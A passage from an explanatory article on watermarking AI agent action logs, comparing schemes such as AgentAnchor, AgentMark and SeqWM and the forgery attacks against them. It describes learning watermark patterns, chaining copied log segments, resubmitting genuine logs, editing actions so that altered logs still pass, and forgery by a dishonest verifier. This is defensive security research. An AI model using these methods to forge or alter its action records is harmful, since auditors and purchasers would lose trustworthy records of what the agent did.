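| Step number and last three actions, in the style of AgentMark | 17 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Last three actions, in the style of SeqWM | 9 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Observation clusters without a session number | 41 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
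| Observation clusters with a fresh session number | 1 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

Clusters alone are easy to learn, because three observations, each in one of four clusters, have only 64 possible combinations. With nearly 50 steps per log, 200 logs would provide about 150 examples of each combination if the steps were spread evenly among them.

The replays don't measure how easily someone could forge AgentMark or SeqWM watermarks, because those schemes use different embedding and detection methods. AgentMark's full context can also include the observation, which makes exact repeats less common. The attacker was also unusually well informed, since the samples included marked versions of the target tasks.

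Rahaman and colleagues prove that a forger who has only seen other sessions has at most about a 0.1% chance of passing each test. The proof assumes that the function producing the step keys looks random to anyone without the secret. In 672 tests with fresh sessions, one forgery succeeded. Their plan required zero successes, so this counted as a failure, but at a rate of 0.1% the chance of at least one success in that many tests is about 50%.

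### Copied logs and trusted parties

It is harder to stop an attacker from copying genuine logs than from learning a watermark's pattern. Ji and colleagues' watermark groups actions by meaning and uses a key to hide which groups it favours. At the best setting, about 1% of forgeries built from new actions passed. But an attacker who copied short sequences from genuine logs and chained them together succeeded 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The copied sequences kept their high scores because every log used the same key.

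A fresh session number should prevent this kind of chaining, because the verifier would score the copied steps with different step keys. But someone could still resubmit a complete, genuine log with its original number. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that the verifier, or the marketplace that starts each session, should issue and record the numbers. The records could then show that a log belongs to an earlier purchase.

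An attacker can also edit a genuine log and keep its session number. After the researchers replaced 30% of the actions in each ALFWorld log, 28 of the 50 logs still passed the check for the named owner, and all ten pools were traced correctly. The researchers treat this as resistance to removal, but it also means that, as with the altered leaflet, someone could insert a harmful purchase into a genuine log and the log could still pass.

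AgentAnchor also requires trust in the logged probabilities. When the researchers altered these probabilities just enough to change the three most likely actions, no ALFWorld log passed verification. The verifier holds the key used to write the mark, so a dishonest verifier could forge a log and attribute it to any of the 256 possible owners.
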